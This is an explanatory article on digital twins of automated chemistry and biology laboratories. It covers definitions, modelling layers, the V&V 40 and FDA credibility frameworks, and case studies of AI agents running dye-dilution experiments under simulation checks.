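# Digital twins of self-driving chemistry and biology laboratories: how they are built, checked and used to test AI agents

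## What a digital twin of a laboratory is

A digital twin of a laboratory is a computer model of a particular automated laboratory that uses data from that laboratory to predict what will happen in an experiment there. Researchers use these models to catch faulty protocols before they waste reagents and machine time. Recently, they have also used them to test AI agents (AI models that use tools to pursue a task over many steps) before giving the agents control of real instruments. According to the US National Academies' *The Digital Twin Landscape* (2024), the term "digital twin" emerged at NASA around 2010 for a simulation that would mirror the life of an individual aerospace vehicle, using sensor data and the history of the fleet.

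### A self-driving laboratory at work

These laboratories are mostly self-driving, meaning that they are automated and software chooses the next experiment from the results of earlier ones. *A dynamic knowledge graph approach to distributed self-driving laboratories* (Bai, Mosbach and colleagues, 2024) describes one with two robots, one in Cambridge and one in Singapore, that worked on the same reaction at the same time. The reaction was an aldol condensation, a standard way of joining two small molecules. Benzaldehyde and acetone combine, with sodium hydroxide as the catalyst, to give benzylideneacetone. The scientists asked for a high yield at a low cost of materials, and let the software vary the amounts of acetone and sodium hydroxide, the temperature, and the time the mixture spent in the reactor.

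In each round, an optimising algorithm proposed values for those four quantities. A scheduling program picked suitable hardware, and other programs converted the values into equipment settings. Pumps fed the liquids into the reactor, and the product went to a liquid chromatograph, which separates a mixture and records a peak for each substance in it. Another program calculated the yield from the peaks. The first conditions were random, and the algorithm chose later ones using the results from both sites. The best yield after three days and 65 experiments was 93%.

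Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, built a simpler version with no reaction in it. Their robot mixes red, yellow and blue food colouring with water, 250 microlitres in all, and a plate reader measures how much light the mixture absorbs. The software then picks another recipe to try to match a target. A statistical optimiser chose the recipes in three campaigns, and the language model Claude Opus 5 chose them in three others. Either way, a campaign of 48 rounds took about four hours. Choosing a recipe took under 20 seconds on average, while pipetting and measuring took about four and a half minutes. A twin is appealing in practice because it could replace this slow step with a predicted reading, provided the prediction was right.

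### Simulators, shadows and twins

A digital twin of a laboratory models one particular installation and changes as data from that installation come in. For a liquid handler (a robot that moves measured volumes of liquid between containers), the twin includes details such as the dye currently on its deck and the slight unevenness of its pipettes. A simulator models a kind of system, so one can write a simulator of a liquid handler without owning one.

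*Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes digital models, shadows and twins by how data move between a physical object and its digital counterpart. In a digital model, people transfer the data by hand in both directions. In a digital shadow, data flow automatically from the object to its counterpart, but a person must transfer any data back. In a digital twin, data flow automatically in both directions. The paper's review of the manufacturing literature found few twins and more models and shadows. Laboratories seem to be in a similar position. *PRISM* (2026), a paper on testing robot protocols in simulation, notes that most laboratory twins document and monitor runs, and that few check a protocol before it runs.

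The National Academies' definition, from the committee report that Willcox, Chung and colleagues (2023) presented, is stricter about prediction and looser about automation. It requires a digital twin to mimic a system's structure, context and behaviour, update dynamically with data from the system, have predictive capability, and inform decisions. A dashboard that only displays a robot's current state is therefore not a digital twin, however good its data feed, because it predicts nothing. The definition also requires interaction in both directions, but a person may be part of the loop. A chemist who reads a prediction and sets up the next experiment accordingly meets this requirement.

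The two definitions differ on whether the dye-mixing project in *A collaborative digital twin built on FAIR data and compute infrastructure* (Deucher, Verduzco and colleagues, 2025) is a digital twin. Participants mix drops of food dye in water, photograph the result and upload the picture. Whenever someone asks for a colour, the software retrains a statistical model on the stored results and proposes a recipe, which a person then mixes. The project has the parts of a twin under the National Academies' definition, but under Kritzinger and colleagues' definition it would be a digital model, since people transfer the data by hand. It is harder to say which physical system it is a twin of, because contributors may use different cameras, and a model trained on everyone's uploads describes no single setup. Even in the published demonstration, where one person did all the mixing, the colour varied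 from sample to sample by about 30 units, on a scale where red, green and blue each run from 0 to 255.

Other systems that carry the name fall on both sides of the line:

- VERID, which Delley, Coller and colleagues (2026) present in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories*, meets both definitions for the things it tracks, because it keeps a live record of the equipment and simulates every block of commands on a copy of that record before the robot runs it.
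- The Cambridge and Singapore system also has an automatic link in both directions, though its predictions of yield come only from the statistical model inside the optimiser.
- MATTERIX, by Darvish, Sohal and colleagues (2026), is a toolkit for simulating chemistry laboratories, and it becomes part of a twin only where someone connects a scene to a real room, for instance by taking the positions of objects from a camera.
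- The "twins" in Wan and Zhu's *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) fail the definition, since they rest on stored laboratory records and have no live link to a laboratory.

*Review of low-cost self-driving laboratories in chemistry and materials science* (Lo, Baird and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "frugal twin" for a cheap physical stand-in for an expensive laboratory, such as a dye mixer that takes the place of a multi-step synthesis platform. A knowledge-graph twin links the twins of many laboratories through one shared network of data and software, as proposed in *The Digital Lab Framework as part of The World Avatar* (Rihm, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The network covers experiments, the people and robots that handle them, and the buildings around them.

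### Four layers, followed through one dilution

A laboratory twin can contain a record of the deck (the robot's work surface), a model of geometry and robot motion, a model of what happens in the liquid, and a model of the measuring instrument. An experiment by Delley and colleagues shows why a twin might need all four. They used a workcell, a group of instruments and robots that operate as one station, to carry out a serial dilution of food dyes in a 96-well plate, a plastic tray of small wells in 8 rows of 12. At each step, the robot moves some liquid from one well into the next and mixes it with the water there. The plan had eleven steps, each meant to halve the concentration, for four dyes, each drawn from two source containers.

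**Deck state.** This layer is bookkeeping. It holds the contents and volume of every well, the number of clean tips left, and whether a lid is on the plate. From the commands alone it can predict that a well will overflow or that the tips will run out. It can also predict concentration, if one assumes perfect mixing:

$$c_{k+1} = c_k \cdot \frac{V_t}{V_t + V_w}$$

Here $c_k$ is the concentration in well $k$, $V_t$ is the volume the robot transfers, and $V_w$ is the volume of water already in the next well. When the two volumes are equal, each step divides the concentration by 2.00, and eleven steps divide it by 2,048.

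In the plate reader's measurements, the concentration fell by a factor of only about 1.4 to 1.5 per step for red, green and yellow, and 1.6 to 1.8 for blue, instead of the expected 2. If the factor were 1.45 for all eleven steps, the last well would be about 60 times weaker than the first instead of 2,048 times, making it about 34 times stronger than the bookkeeping predicts. The deck record would not reveal this error, because the robot had carried out every transfer in the protocol.

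More data do not always close this gap. *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers* (2026) describes a camera system that compares the deck with the expected layout in about two seconds and reports any missing or misplaced labware. This keeps part of the deck record accurate. But the system does not measure liquid volumes or detect when a single tip is missing, so a twin that relied on it would still take its volumes from the commands.

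**Geometry and motion.** A geometric model represents the shapes and positions of tips, wells and arms, and predicts collisions and whether a tip can reach the liquid. In the failed dilution, the protocol sent the tips to a height of 0 mm, the floor of the well. A model with nominal dimensions puts every tip at exactly that height, but the real tips differed slightly, and some pressed flat against the plastic, which partly blocked their openings. A model that included these tolerances could have warned of contact. It could not have predicted how much dye would get out of a partly blocked tip, because a geometric model does not include flow.

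**Process and kinetics.** A process model consists of equations for how material, heat or cells change during an experiment. In this experiment, it would have to describe mixing. The dye was denser than the water and stayed near the bottom, where the tips drew their next portion. If $\varphi$ is the share of a well's dye that the robot carries into the next well, each step dilutes by a factor of $1/\varphi$. Perfect mixing gives $\varphi = 0.5$, a dilution factor of 2. Delley and colleagues put the actual value of $\varphi$ at roughly 0.68 to 0.70. The AI agent running the experiment had suspected poor mixing, and a human operator found the detailed cause from side-view video of the plate. The agent then raised the tips to 1.5 mm and mixed by drawing liquid near the bottom and releasing it near the surface. The dilution factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

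A kinetic model is a process model that gives the rates of reactions or of growth. This example doesn't need one, because food dye in water does not react. The aldol condensation would need one that covers side reactions as well as the main reaction. Bai and colleagues found that increasing acetone beyond 30 equivalents (30 molecules for each molecule of benzaldehyde) lowered the yield, which they attributed to side products.

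**Measurement.** Even a perfect process model predicts a concentration, and a plate reader reports absorbance. Over a limited range the two are proportional (the Beer–Lambert law):

$$A = \varepsilon\, c\, \ell$$

where $\varepsilon$ describes how strongly the dye absorbs at the chosen wavelength and $\ell$ is the length of the light's path through the liquid. A strong solution lets through too little light to measure, and a weak one disappears in the error of the instrument. For the reader that Qin and colleagues used, the stated accuracy at most wavelengths is 1% of the reading plus 0.010 units, for absorbances up to 2. Start a dilution at an absorbance of 2.0, halve it eight times, and the dye contributes about 0.008, less than the fixed part of that error. The last wells of an eleven-step dilution would then say very little about whether the robot had diluted them properly. An instrument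 model can predict this before anyone fills a plate. It cannot tell that the concentration fed into it was wrong.

If a twin lacks this layer, instrument faults look like chemical results. In Singapore, the chromatograph failed after about ten hours, and the software misidentified another peak as the reference substance. It calculated a yield above 3,500%, which the system discarded as abnormal. In Cambridge, a small shift made the software miss the product peak. The resulting yield of 0% went into the optimiser as if the reaction had failed, though by luck it did not change the best results.

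### Verification, calibration, validation and fidelity

Verification means checking that the software solves its equations and follows its rules correctly, which doesn't require a laboratory. For the dilution, a tester would enter eleven equal-volume transfers and check that the program returns a factor of 2,048, that no liquid appears or vanishes, and that the tip count is right. A program could pass every such test and still be wrong about the plate by a factor of 34, because it correctly applies the false assumption that mixing is perfect.

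Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters to fit measurements. With $\varphi$ set to 0.69 for red, green and yellow and to about 0.59 for blue, the model matches the average behaviour of the first plate. It does not match the individual series, because some tips were blocked and others were not, and the series differed too widely for a single value of $\varphi$ per dye to reproduce them. The error that remains even with the best parameter values, because the equations leave something out, is called model discrepancy. The calibrated value also went out of date once the agent had changed the tip height and the mixing. The right value was then between 0.50 and 0.52, and a twin still using 0.69 would have been worse than one never fitted to any data.

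Validation is the check of how closely a model's predictions match reality for a stated use. A fair check uses a held-out experiment, one whose result nobody used to build or calibrate the model. The use matters because the simple bookkeeping model may be adequate for deciding whether the robot has enough tips to finish, but it was useless for predicting the colour of the last well under the first protocol. The National Academies treat validation as a continual process, because the physical system, the data and the questions all change. A new batch of tips or a denser dye would be reason enough to repeat it.

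Fidelity is how closely a twin reproduces a named property of the real laboratory under named conditions. Delley and colleagues call VERID "high-fidelity", and Darvish and colleagues say the same of the twins that MATTERIX is meant to create, but the phrase means little when applied to a whole twin. For one step of the corrected protocol, a model that assumes perfect mixing predicts a dilution factor of 2.00, which is within about 4% of the measured factors. If those factors hold for eleven steps, the last well contains between 6% and 57% more dye than the model predicts. At a tip height of 0 mm, the same model is badly wrong from the first step. A usable claim of fidelity would have to be about as narrow as saying that, for these four dyes, with vertical mixing and the tips 1.5 mm above the well floor, the twin predicts the dilution in one step to within about 4%.

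## Stating what the twin must predict, and how accurately

Whether a prediction within 4% is good enough depends on what someone will do with it, so the builder of a twin should write down the intended use before modelling anything. Engineers who model medical devices call this statement the context of use: the exact question the model is to answer, and the decision that depends on the answer. For a twin of the aldol reactor, with invented numbers, it might read:

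> The twin must predict the yield of benzylideneacetone that the chromatograph will report, for 5 to 30 equivalents of acetone, temperatures of 30 to 60 °C and reaction times of 5 to 20 minutes, with a fixed amount of sodium hydroxide. A chemist will use the predictions to pick three of ten candidate conditions to run in the laboratory. Picking a poor condition wastes one run. Leaving out a good one is worse, because nobody will run it and discover the mistake.

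The twin needs a model of the instrument as well as the reaction because the statement specifies the value "that the chromatograph will report". The limit of 30 equivalents excludes the region where side products lowered the yield in the Cambridge and Singapore experiments. The statement includes the three laboratory runs because a context of use should also describe the other evidence behind the decision, as Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021) explain in *In silico trials*.

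### Four uses of one twin

To catch protocols that cannot run, a twin must track exactly what is on the deck, how much liquid each well holds, how many tips remain and which commands each instrument accepts, but it does not need to model any chemistry. A missed fault usually does more harm than a false alarm, which a scientist can dismiss in a few minutes, although people stop reading alarms if most of them are false. A protocol that passes this check can run to the end, but the experiment can still fail, as the dye dilution did.

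A twin used to plan robot paths needs the shapes and positions of objects, but mostly not the contents of the wells. The accuracy needed varies across the deck. An error of a centimetre may be harmless where the arm crosses open space, but at the bottom of a well an error of a millimetre can determine whether a tip touches the plastic. Crude shapes are acceptable as long as they are slightly too big, because underestimating a clearance makes the arm take a longer route, while overestimating it makes the arm hit something.

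Choosing reaction conditions reverses these priorities. The simulated deck can be little more than a list of names, but the kinetic model has to get the differences in yield between conditions right. The yields themselves can be wrong, since a twin that overestimates every yield by ten percentage points still leads to the same choice of conditions.

Grading an AI agent is the hardest use to specify, because nobody knows in advance what the agent will try. The twin must pass and fail the same work as the real laboratory would, even after mistakes that no trained chemist would make, and it must return realistic readings and error messages. Exact yields matter only near the pass mark, and the graphics can be crude unless the agent works from camera images. A wrong grade could put an incompetent agent in charge of instruments or keep a competent one away from them. *Credibility Evidence for Computational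 Patient Models* covers a close parallel in medicine, the simulated patients that engineers use to develop devices that adjust treatment automatically.

One twin can serve all four uses if some of its parts are modelled in more detail than others. Willcox and colleagues recommend matching a twin's fidelity to its purpose, the available computing power and the acceptable cost, and they expect some twins to mix detailed, simplified and surrogate models.

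### Matching the evidence to the risk

A context of use says what the twin must predict, but not how much proof anyone should demand before relying on it. For medical devices, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has a standard procedure for deciding this, known as V&V 40 and published as ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018). It does not teach the user how to verify or validate a model. It helps the user decide how rigorous that work has to be. Applied to the aldol twin, the steps are:

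1. State the question of interest, which is the decision itself: "Which three of these ten conditions should we run?"
2. State the context of use, including any evidence that does not come from the model.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines two things. Model influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the decision were wrong.
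4. Set credibility goals in proportion to that risk. *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* lists the standard's thirteen factors, which range from software quality and users' mistakes to the choice of test samples and the comparison of outputs.
5. Carry out the verification and validation, and estimate the uncertainties.
6. Ask whether that evidence applies to the intended use, and then whether it is enough.

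Applicability, or how relevant the validation tests are to the model's intended use, is easy to neglect. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a hip implant model that engineers validate by measuring strain on a synthetic bone in a bench test. Its users then apply it to patients with different bones and different ways of moving. A laboratory does the same if it validates a liquid-handling model with food dye in water and then uses it for a buffer thick with glycerol.

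The third step is clearest in an example from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) document *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which takes its treatment of risk from V&V 40. An AI model inspects images of every vial of an injectable drug to check the fill level. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. In a second example, an AI model alone decides which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose, although the drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. The risk is high because influence and consequence are both high.

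The consequence of a wrong decision is the same however the decision was modelled, but a laboratory can reduce the twin's influence by adding another check. If a technician tries each new protocol with plain water first, the decision depends less on the twin, so the twin needs less evidence behind it. A bad recipe for the dye-mixing robot wastes about five minutes, so a rough model is accurate enough. The same model would need far more evidence if its output alone decided whether an agent could run shared equipment overnight.

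V&V 40 leaves much to judgement. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, a paper on simulating blood flow, notes that deciding whether a model is sufficiently validated is often subjective. Two careful teams could assign different risks to the same twin, but the procedure requires them to write down their reasons, so they can see where they disagree.

The 2018 edition is still current. ASME (2026) now lists it as VVUQ 40, alongside a new worked example about part of an artificial knee. ASME has also published the *Guide to a Model Life Cycle Approach* (2026), which covers a manufacturing model from first requirements to retirement.

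### What the National Academies and the FDA recommend

The National Academies' report adds uncertainty quantification to verification and validation. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how uncertain a prediction is and how much each source of error contributes. The National Academies want a twin's output to include a level of confidence. A predicted yield of 84% could justify dropping a condition if the uncertainty is one percentage point, but probably not if it is ten.

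Willcox and colleagues concluded that developers should build all three activities into a twin from the start. They found that methods for assessing fidelity are mature for some models, such as differential equations describing a single component, but less mature for empirical models and for systems that couple several kinds of physics. A laboratory twin often contains both kinds of model. But they address their formal recommendation on validation to US federal agencies, which they urge to make validation an integral part of new digital twin programmes. The report is advisory and gives no numerical threshold.

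The FDA's guidance is more practical, and it covers AI models, whereas V&V 40 is limited to physics-based models. This matters for twins that contain surrogate models. The FDA recommends testing a model on held-out data, for example from different batches, and reporting every performance estimate with a confidence interval. Riskier uses call for stricter acceptance criteria. If a person will work with the model, the two should be tested together. If a model falls short, its developer can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test it more rigorously or give it more data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the context of use.

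This guidance is a nonbinding draft from January 2025. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's page updated in October 2026, still describes it as a nonbinding draft. RAPS's *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* reported that the FDA's drug centre planned further AI guidance, but Bilodeau's *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (2026) described how the departure of the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left the pace of the agency's work uncertain. A search for a newer version may need the term "super intelligence", which the FDA (2026) now uses in place of "artificial intelligence". The draft excludes drug discovery, which puts many self-driving laboratories outside its scope, though they can still use its method.

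### From a ranking to a tolerance

None of these documents turns a laboratory's request into a number. Suppose the request is that the twin should "rank ten reaction conditions correctly", and that the true yields, which the builder does not know, are 93, 92, 90, 84, 78, 71, 65, 57, 48 and 40%. If every prediction lies within $\delta$ percentage points of the true yield, the twin is certain to put two conditions in the right order when the gap $g$ between them is more than twice $\delta$:

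$$\delta < \frac{g}{2}$$

The smallest gap here is one point, so a perfect ranking is guaranteed only if every prediction is within half a point.

The laboratory could hardly check this. Suppose that repeated runs of one condition scatter with a standard deviation $s$ of 2 points, which is the repeatability of the whole procedure, including the assay. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the chance that single runs put two conditions in the wrong order is

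$$P = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the conditions that yield 93% and 92%, $P$ is about 36%. To get that pair in the right order 95% of the time, the laboratory would have to run each condition 22 times and compare the averages. A chemist would be unlikely to care which of the two came first.

A better requirement starts from the smallest difference that matters. If the chemist cares about differences of 5 points or more, the twin must rank one condition above another whenever its true yield is at least 5 points higher. This gives a tolerance of just under 2.5 points on each predicted yield, which the builder can set without knowing any of the yields. Five points is also close to the smallest difference the laboratory can resolve, since single runs put two conditions that far apart in the wrong order about 4% of the time.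 A twin that meets this tolerance might misorder the top three conditions, but it would still identify the right three.

The tolerance is stricter than a ranking strictly needs, because an error that is the same for every condition cancels out. If $e_i$ and $e_j$ are the errors in two predictions, the order is safe whenever

$$|e_i - e_j| < g$$

so it is enough to keep errors in the predicted *differences* below 5 points. A laboratory that also wanted to estimate the cost per gram of product would need a separate tolerance on the yield itself.

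Nobody can observe the true yield, so predictions must be checked against measured runs. Even a perfect prediction would differ from a single run by more than 2.5 points about 21% of the time, but from the average of four runs only about 1% of the time. The requirement should therefore state the number of repeat runs as well as the tolerance. The builder should fix both before seeing any results, because afterwards it is too tempting to choose a tolerance that the model happens to meet.

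*Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* applies similar reasoning to a threshold. Its simulation predicts whether the stress on flowing blood is low enough not to damage red blood cells. The further the predicted stress is from the level that causes damage, the larger the error can be without changing the decision. The paper argues that the acceptable error should also depend on the model risk.

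Knowing the decision also helps in choosing experiments for calibration. *Optimal Experimental Design using Eigenvalue-Based Criteria with Pyomo.DoE* (Laky, Lilonfe and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of selecting the experiments that would be most informative about a model's unknown parameters. One common criterion, D-optimality, tends to favour parameters that the data can already determine well, and can neglect those that remain most uncertain. E-optimality targets the least certain combination of parameters. If the ranking depends on the rate of a side reaction that the existing data barely constrain, a laboratory using D-optimality could waste time on the wrong experiments.

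### Standards for products, experiments that change

V&V 40 is for medical devices and the FDA's draft is for medicines. A manufacturer may sell the same product for years, so a long credibility study can be worthwhile. A self-driving laboratory may switch to another reaction within a week, so it would no longer be running the experiment its twin describes by the time such a study was finished.

There is a technical side to this objection as well. Viceconti and colleagues divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

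$$O - \hat{O} = \alpha_I + \varepsilon_f + \nu_{f,I}$$

Here $O$ is the observed result and $\hat{O}$ is the prediction. The term $\alpha_I$ comes from errors in the input data, $\varepsilon_f$ is the model discrepancy, and $\nu_{f,I}$ comes from solving the equations approximately. Conventional validation averages many comparisons to estimate $\varepsilon_f$. This works if the input errors average to zero and the numerical errors are small. Trusting the model between the tested conditions also requires assuming that $\varepsilon_f$ changes smoothly.

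Laboratories can break these assumptions. If a liquid handler always delivers slightly less than the command specifies, more repeats will not remove the error, and the pipetting fault will look like an effect of the chemistry. If a product suddenly precipitates and blocks a tube, the error does not grow smoothly. Viceconti and colleagues argue that purely statistical models "are never truly validated", because the only support for them is that they have worked so far. For models that combine known equations with fitted parts, they advise against trusting any prediction outside the range of validated inputs. This is a severe restriction for a laboratory whose purpose is to explore, because outside that range the twin can suggest an experiment but cannot replace it.

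The objection holds for the long study, but the procedure is still usable. Rewriting the question, the context of use and the consequences of error takes perhaps an hour for a new reaction. Most decisions in a self-driving laboratory also need only modest evidence, because they carry little risk when the next run will expose a bad prediction. Medical modellers already deal with a changing subject when they build a separate model for each patient. *Credibility Assessment of the Patient-Specific Modeling of the Aneurysmal Ascending Thoracic Aorta* applies verification, validation and uncertainty quantification to such models.

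Some evidence can be reused too, if the builder validates the layers of the twin separately. Tests of pipetting with watery liquids between 50 and 200 microlitres still apply when the dye changes from red to blue, but not when the liquid becomes viscous. A kinetic model needs fresh evidence for every new reaction. The builder should also run a short test of the whole chain after each major change, because the National Academies warn that connecting the parts of a twin can create new instabilities.

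The builder can decide in advance which changes count as major. For AI models used in manufacturing, the FDA recommends a maintenance plan with performance measures, a monitoring schedule and triggers for retesting. Besides new tips and liquids, the triggers in a laboratory might include two predictions in a row outside the tolerance, or a software update on an instrument.

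## Modelling the equipment, the liquids and the robots

A laboratory can usually keep its twin's model of the equipment when its chemistry changes. Some twins only keep a record of the deck and update it with simple rules. Others calculate how objects move, touch and fall. Record-keeping takes far less computing and catches many of the mistakes that would ruin a run.

### A tree of plates, wells and tips

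Wierenga, Golas and colleagues (2023), in *PyLabRobot*, present an open-source Python library that controls liquid handlers from Hamilton, Tecan and Opentrons with the same commands. It represents the deck as a tree. The deck is the root, the carriers that hold plates branch off the deck, the plates branch off the carriers, and the wells branch off the plates. The library stores each item's position relative to its parent, the item one level up, and adds these positions together to locate a well on the deck:

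$$p_{\text{well on deck}} = p_{\text{carrier}} + p_{\text{plate}} + p_{\text{well}}$$

If a robot arm moves a plate, the library updates only the plate's entry, and all 96 wells move with it. The library can also use the tree to enforce physical limits. For example, a carrier has a fixed number of spots, and the library raises an error if a protocol puts a plate in a spot that already holds one.

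Each well, trough and mounted tip has a volume tracker. When the robot transfers a volume $v$ from well $i$ to well $j$, the recorded volumes change as follows:

$$V_i \rightarrow V_i - v, \qquad V_j \rightarrow V_j + v$$

A twin that also tracks a dissolved dye moves a matching share of it. If the source well contains an amount $n_i$ of dye, the amount that moves is

$$\Delta n = \frac{v}{V_i}\, n_i$$

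This is a mass balance, because whatever leaves one container arrives in another. The software can use it to reject a command if $v$ is larger than $V_i$, because the tip would draw air, or if $V_j + v$ is larger than the capacity of well $j$, because the well would overflow.

PyLabRobot makes these checks before it sends anything to the machine. It compares each operation with the current state of the deck and with the operations already waiting in a queue. If the robot completes the whole queue, the library saves the new state. If anything fails, it deletes the queued changes, and its record may no longer match the deck, because a robot that fails on the fifth of eight transfers has already carried out the first four.

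The library also comes with a simulator that runs in a web browser. It accepts the same commands as a real robot and shows tips and liquids moving on the deck, so people can write and test protocols without owning a liquid handler.

### Running each protocol on a copy first

Google's VERID extends PyLabRobot's records, which belong to a single script, by keeping them on a server from one script to the next. It also covers the whole workcell, which in Delley and colleagues' experiments consisted of a Hamilton liquid handler, a plate reader and a small robot arm. Besides positions and volumes, VERID records the identity of each reagent, the height of the liquid in each container, and whether a lid blocks access to a plate. An AI agent can look up the volume in well C3, for example, before it writes a command that uses that well.

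The agent writes its protocol in command blocks, each covering one stage of the experiment, such as a dilution series. Every block goes through the same steps:

1. VERID copies the current state of the workcell.
2. It runs the block on the copy, skipping over incubations and other waiting times, and tracks volumes, tips, positions and elapsed time.
3. If the block breaks a rule, for instance by pipetting into a plate with a lid on, the agent gets an error and can revise it.
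4. When the agent submits a block to the robot, VERID checks it again against the live state, which may have changed since the first check.
5. The robot runs the block, and VERID updates the live record and saves it with video and a log of every command.

A persistent record is also useful when something breaks. In the corrected run of the dye dilution, an instrument error interrupted the experiment after the robot had finished pipetting. The record still listed the plate and its contents, so the agent moved the plate out of the reader, calibrated the empty reader and then took the measurements. A script that had lost its state would probably have had to start again with a new plate.

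Delley and colleagues' second case study shows how the simulation is used during planning. The agent had to bring four concentrated dye stocks, each in its own column of a reagent trough, to a set absorbance. Each column could hold 15.7 mL and the target volume was 12 mL, so there was room to dilute by a factor of only about 1.3. The strength of the stocks was uncertain by more than that, so the agent could not simply add water until it reached the set absorbance. It planned instead to top up each column, measure the concentration, remove some of the liquid and then dilute the rest.

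To mix a column, the agent tried to lower all eight pipetting channels into it at once. The simulator rejected the move because eight tips span at least 72.0 mm and the column was 71.2 mm long. The agent switched to seven channels, which span 63.0 mm, and took its samples in two passes of four channels each. On a real robot, the original command could have driven a tip into the wall of the trough.

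The simulator may have blocked a move that would have worked. The numbers match an allowance of 9 mm per channel, which may be more than the tips need. If neighbouring channels are 9 mm apart, the centres of the outer two are 63 mm apart, and eight tips would fit into 71.2 mm as long as each was narrower than 8.2 mm. The rejection had little immediate effect, because the agent found an alternative within the same turn, but the choice of seven channels mattered later in the experiment.

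### What vendors' simulators check

Manufacturers have offered protocol simulators for years. Opentrons' *Execute and Simulate* documents a function that runs a protocol on virtual hardware and returns a log of the commands the robot would carry out. *Opentrons introduces dynamic simulation, visualization for AI-generated lab workflows* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that the company announced a graphical version for its Flex robot in March 2026. A scientist can step through a protocol of 10,000 or more actions and watch the liquid levels change. Opentrons says that if the protocol contains an error, the user can see every successful step before it.

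Hamilton's control software can simulate protocols too, including those that users write in Python with the tool described in *Enabling high‐throughput biology with flexible open‐source automation*. The simulation in Agilent's *Simulating the protocol run* focuses on timing. It can reveal deadlocks, in which the workcell cannot continue, and periods when the robot is idle. It can also show that some plates spend longer than others at a critical step, which could distort a comparison between them.

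These simulators share many checks with VERID but differ mainly in their starting state. Opentrons' graphical version needs only a protocol file and the company's app, so a scientist can check a protocol while the robot is busy. However, the simulation has to start from the deck described in the file, which won't reflect that an earlier run used up half a rack of tips, for example. VERID starts from the state that earlier runs left behind, so it can reject a protocol that would have been fine the day before.

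*UniLabOS* (2025) describes an intermediate design that also builds on PyLabRobot. Before a run, the system tracks volumes to check the protocol's logic and uses a separate collision detector to check the paths for loading and unloading labware. An AI agent can query the labware's live state while planning.

A live record still goes wrong if somebody moves a plate by hand without recording the move in the software. Tecan sells a camera check called DeckCheck, which photographs the loaded deck and compares the picture with a stored reference. According to *A Passive AI System for Verifying Physical State on Automated Liquid Handlers*, Tecan's manual lists differences that this check cannot flag, including the wrong type of tip and a plate turned by 180 degrees. If a plate were turned this way, well A1 would be where a state-tracking twin's record has H12, and the twin would assign every volume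 to the wrong well.

The paper's own system recognises types of labware instead of comparing pictures. On a fully loaded deck it classified 331 of 348 items correctly (95.1%). Most of the errors involved one aluminium block, which was misclassified as a similar block in 15 of 29 images. The system only displays its result and cannot stop a run, so a twin would need a further link to correct its record using the camera's findings.

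### Two errors that volume accounting missed

The first protocol for the eleven-step dye dilution passed VERID's simulation, but the dye settled at the bottom of the real wells. The mass balance could not predict this because it assumes that the dye is evenly mixed through the liquid, so all the concentrations could be wrong even if the recorded volumes were correct.

The second case study exposed a different assumption, that a tip releases exactly the programmed volume. After the robot diluted the four dyes, the wells filled by channel 8 absorbed 28 to 47% less light than those filled by the other channels. Adjacent levels of the dilution series also disagreed by 15 to 20%. Channel 8 appeared to be drawing too little liquid.

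The agent designed a test that began with dry tips on all eight channels. All eight gave nearly the same absorbance, about 1.58, so channel 8 was not faulty. The agent then repeated the original procedure, in which channels 1 to 7 mixed the trough while channel 8 stayed out of it, and channel 8's absorbance was again about 28% lower than the rest. Finally, the agent mixed with channels 2 to 8 and left channel 1 dry. Channel 8's absorbance rose to 2.20 and channel 1's fell to 1.58.

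Channel 8 had been right all along. Mixing the trough had coated the inside of the other seven tips with concentrated dye, and this film washed into the wells during the next mixing step. Delley and colleagues put the extra volume at 4.9 microlitres. If $f$ is the volume of the film, the dye that reaches the well is

$$v_{\text{actual}} = v + f$$

For an intended transfer of 12 microlitres, this gives 16.9, which is 41% too much. For 24 microlitres it gives 28.9, or 20% too much. The larger transfer should deliver twice as much dye as the smaller one but delivers only 1.71 times as much. This 14.5% shortfall matches the offset the agent had found between those two levels.

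The seven-channel workaround helped here by accident. If all eight tips had entered the trough, all eight would probably have carried the film, and the channels would have matched while all delivering 41% too much dye. Repeating the experiment would not have revealed the problem either. The mismatch between the 12 and 24 microlitre levels would have been the main clue.

To add the film to the model, a builder would need an entry for the liquid on each tip's walls, a rule for when mixing washes it off, and a measurement of its volume. But that measurement would hold only for this kind of tip, this dye and this way of mixing, and nobody would have known to make it before seeing the error. Delley and colleagues store such lessons as written rules, which agents in their third case study passed on to later runs.

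Sensors can replace some of the assumptions with measurements. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Hamilton's machines can record the pressure in each pipetting channel and compare it with the expected curve, and that Tecan has a similar system. A pressure sensor might detect a partly blocked tip. It would be much less likely to detect dye that had settled at the bottom of a well, because the tip would still draw the right volume of liquid, even though the liquid contained the wrong amount of dye.

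The cheaper Opentrons OT-2 has no such sensors, so Setty and colleagues pointed a webcam at the pipette. Software compares four images from each transfer with images of normal transfers and sends doubtful cases to an AI model that interprets images. In a live demonstration with five attempts at each fault, the system caught a missing tip every time and an incomplete dispense of red or yellow dye three times out of five. It caught every incomplete dye dispense when the AI model checked all transfers. With water, it caught none when the model checked only doubtful cases and one in five when it checked all transfers. This is a serious limitation because many buffers are as clear as water.

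### Simulating motion, heat and simple reactions

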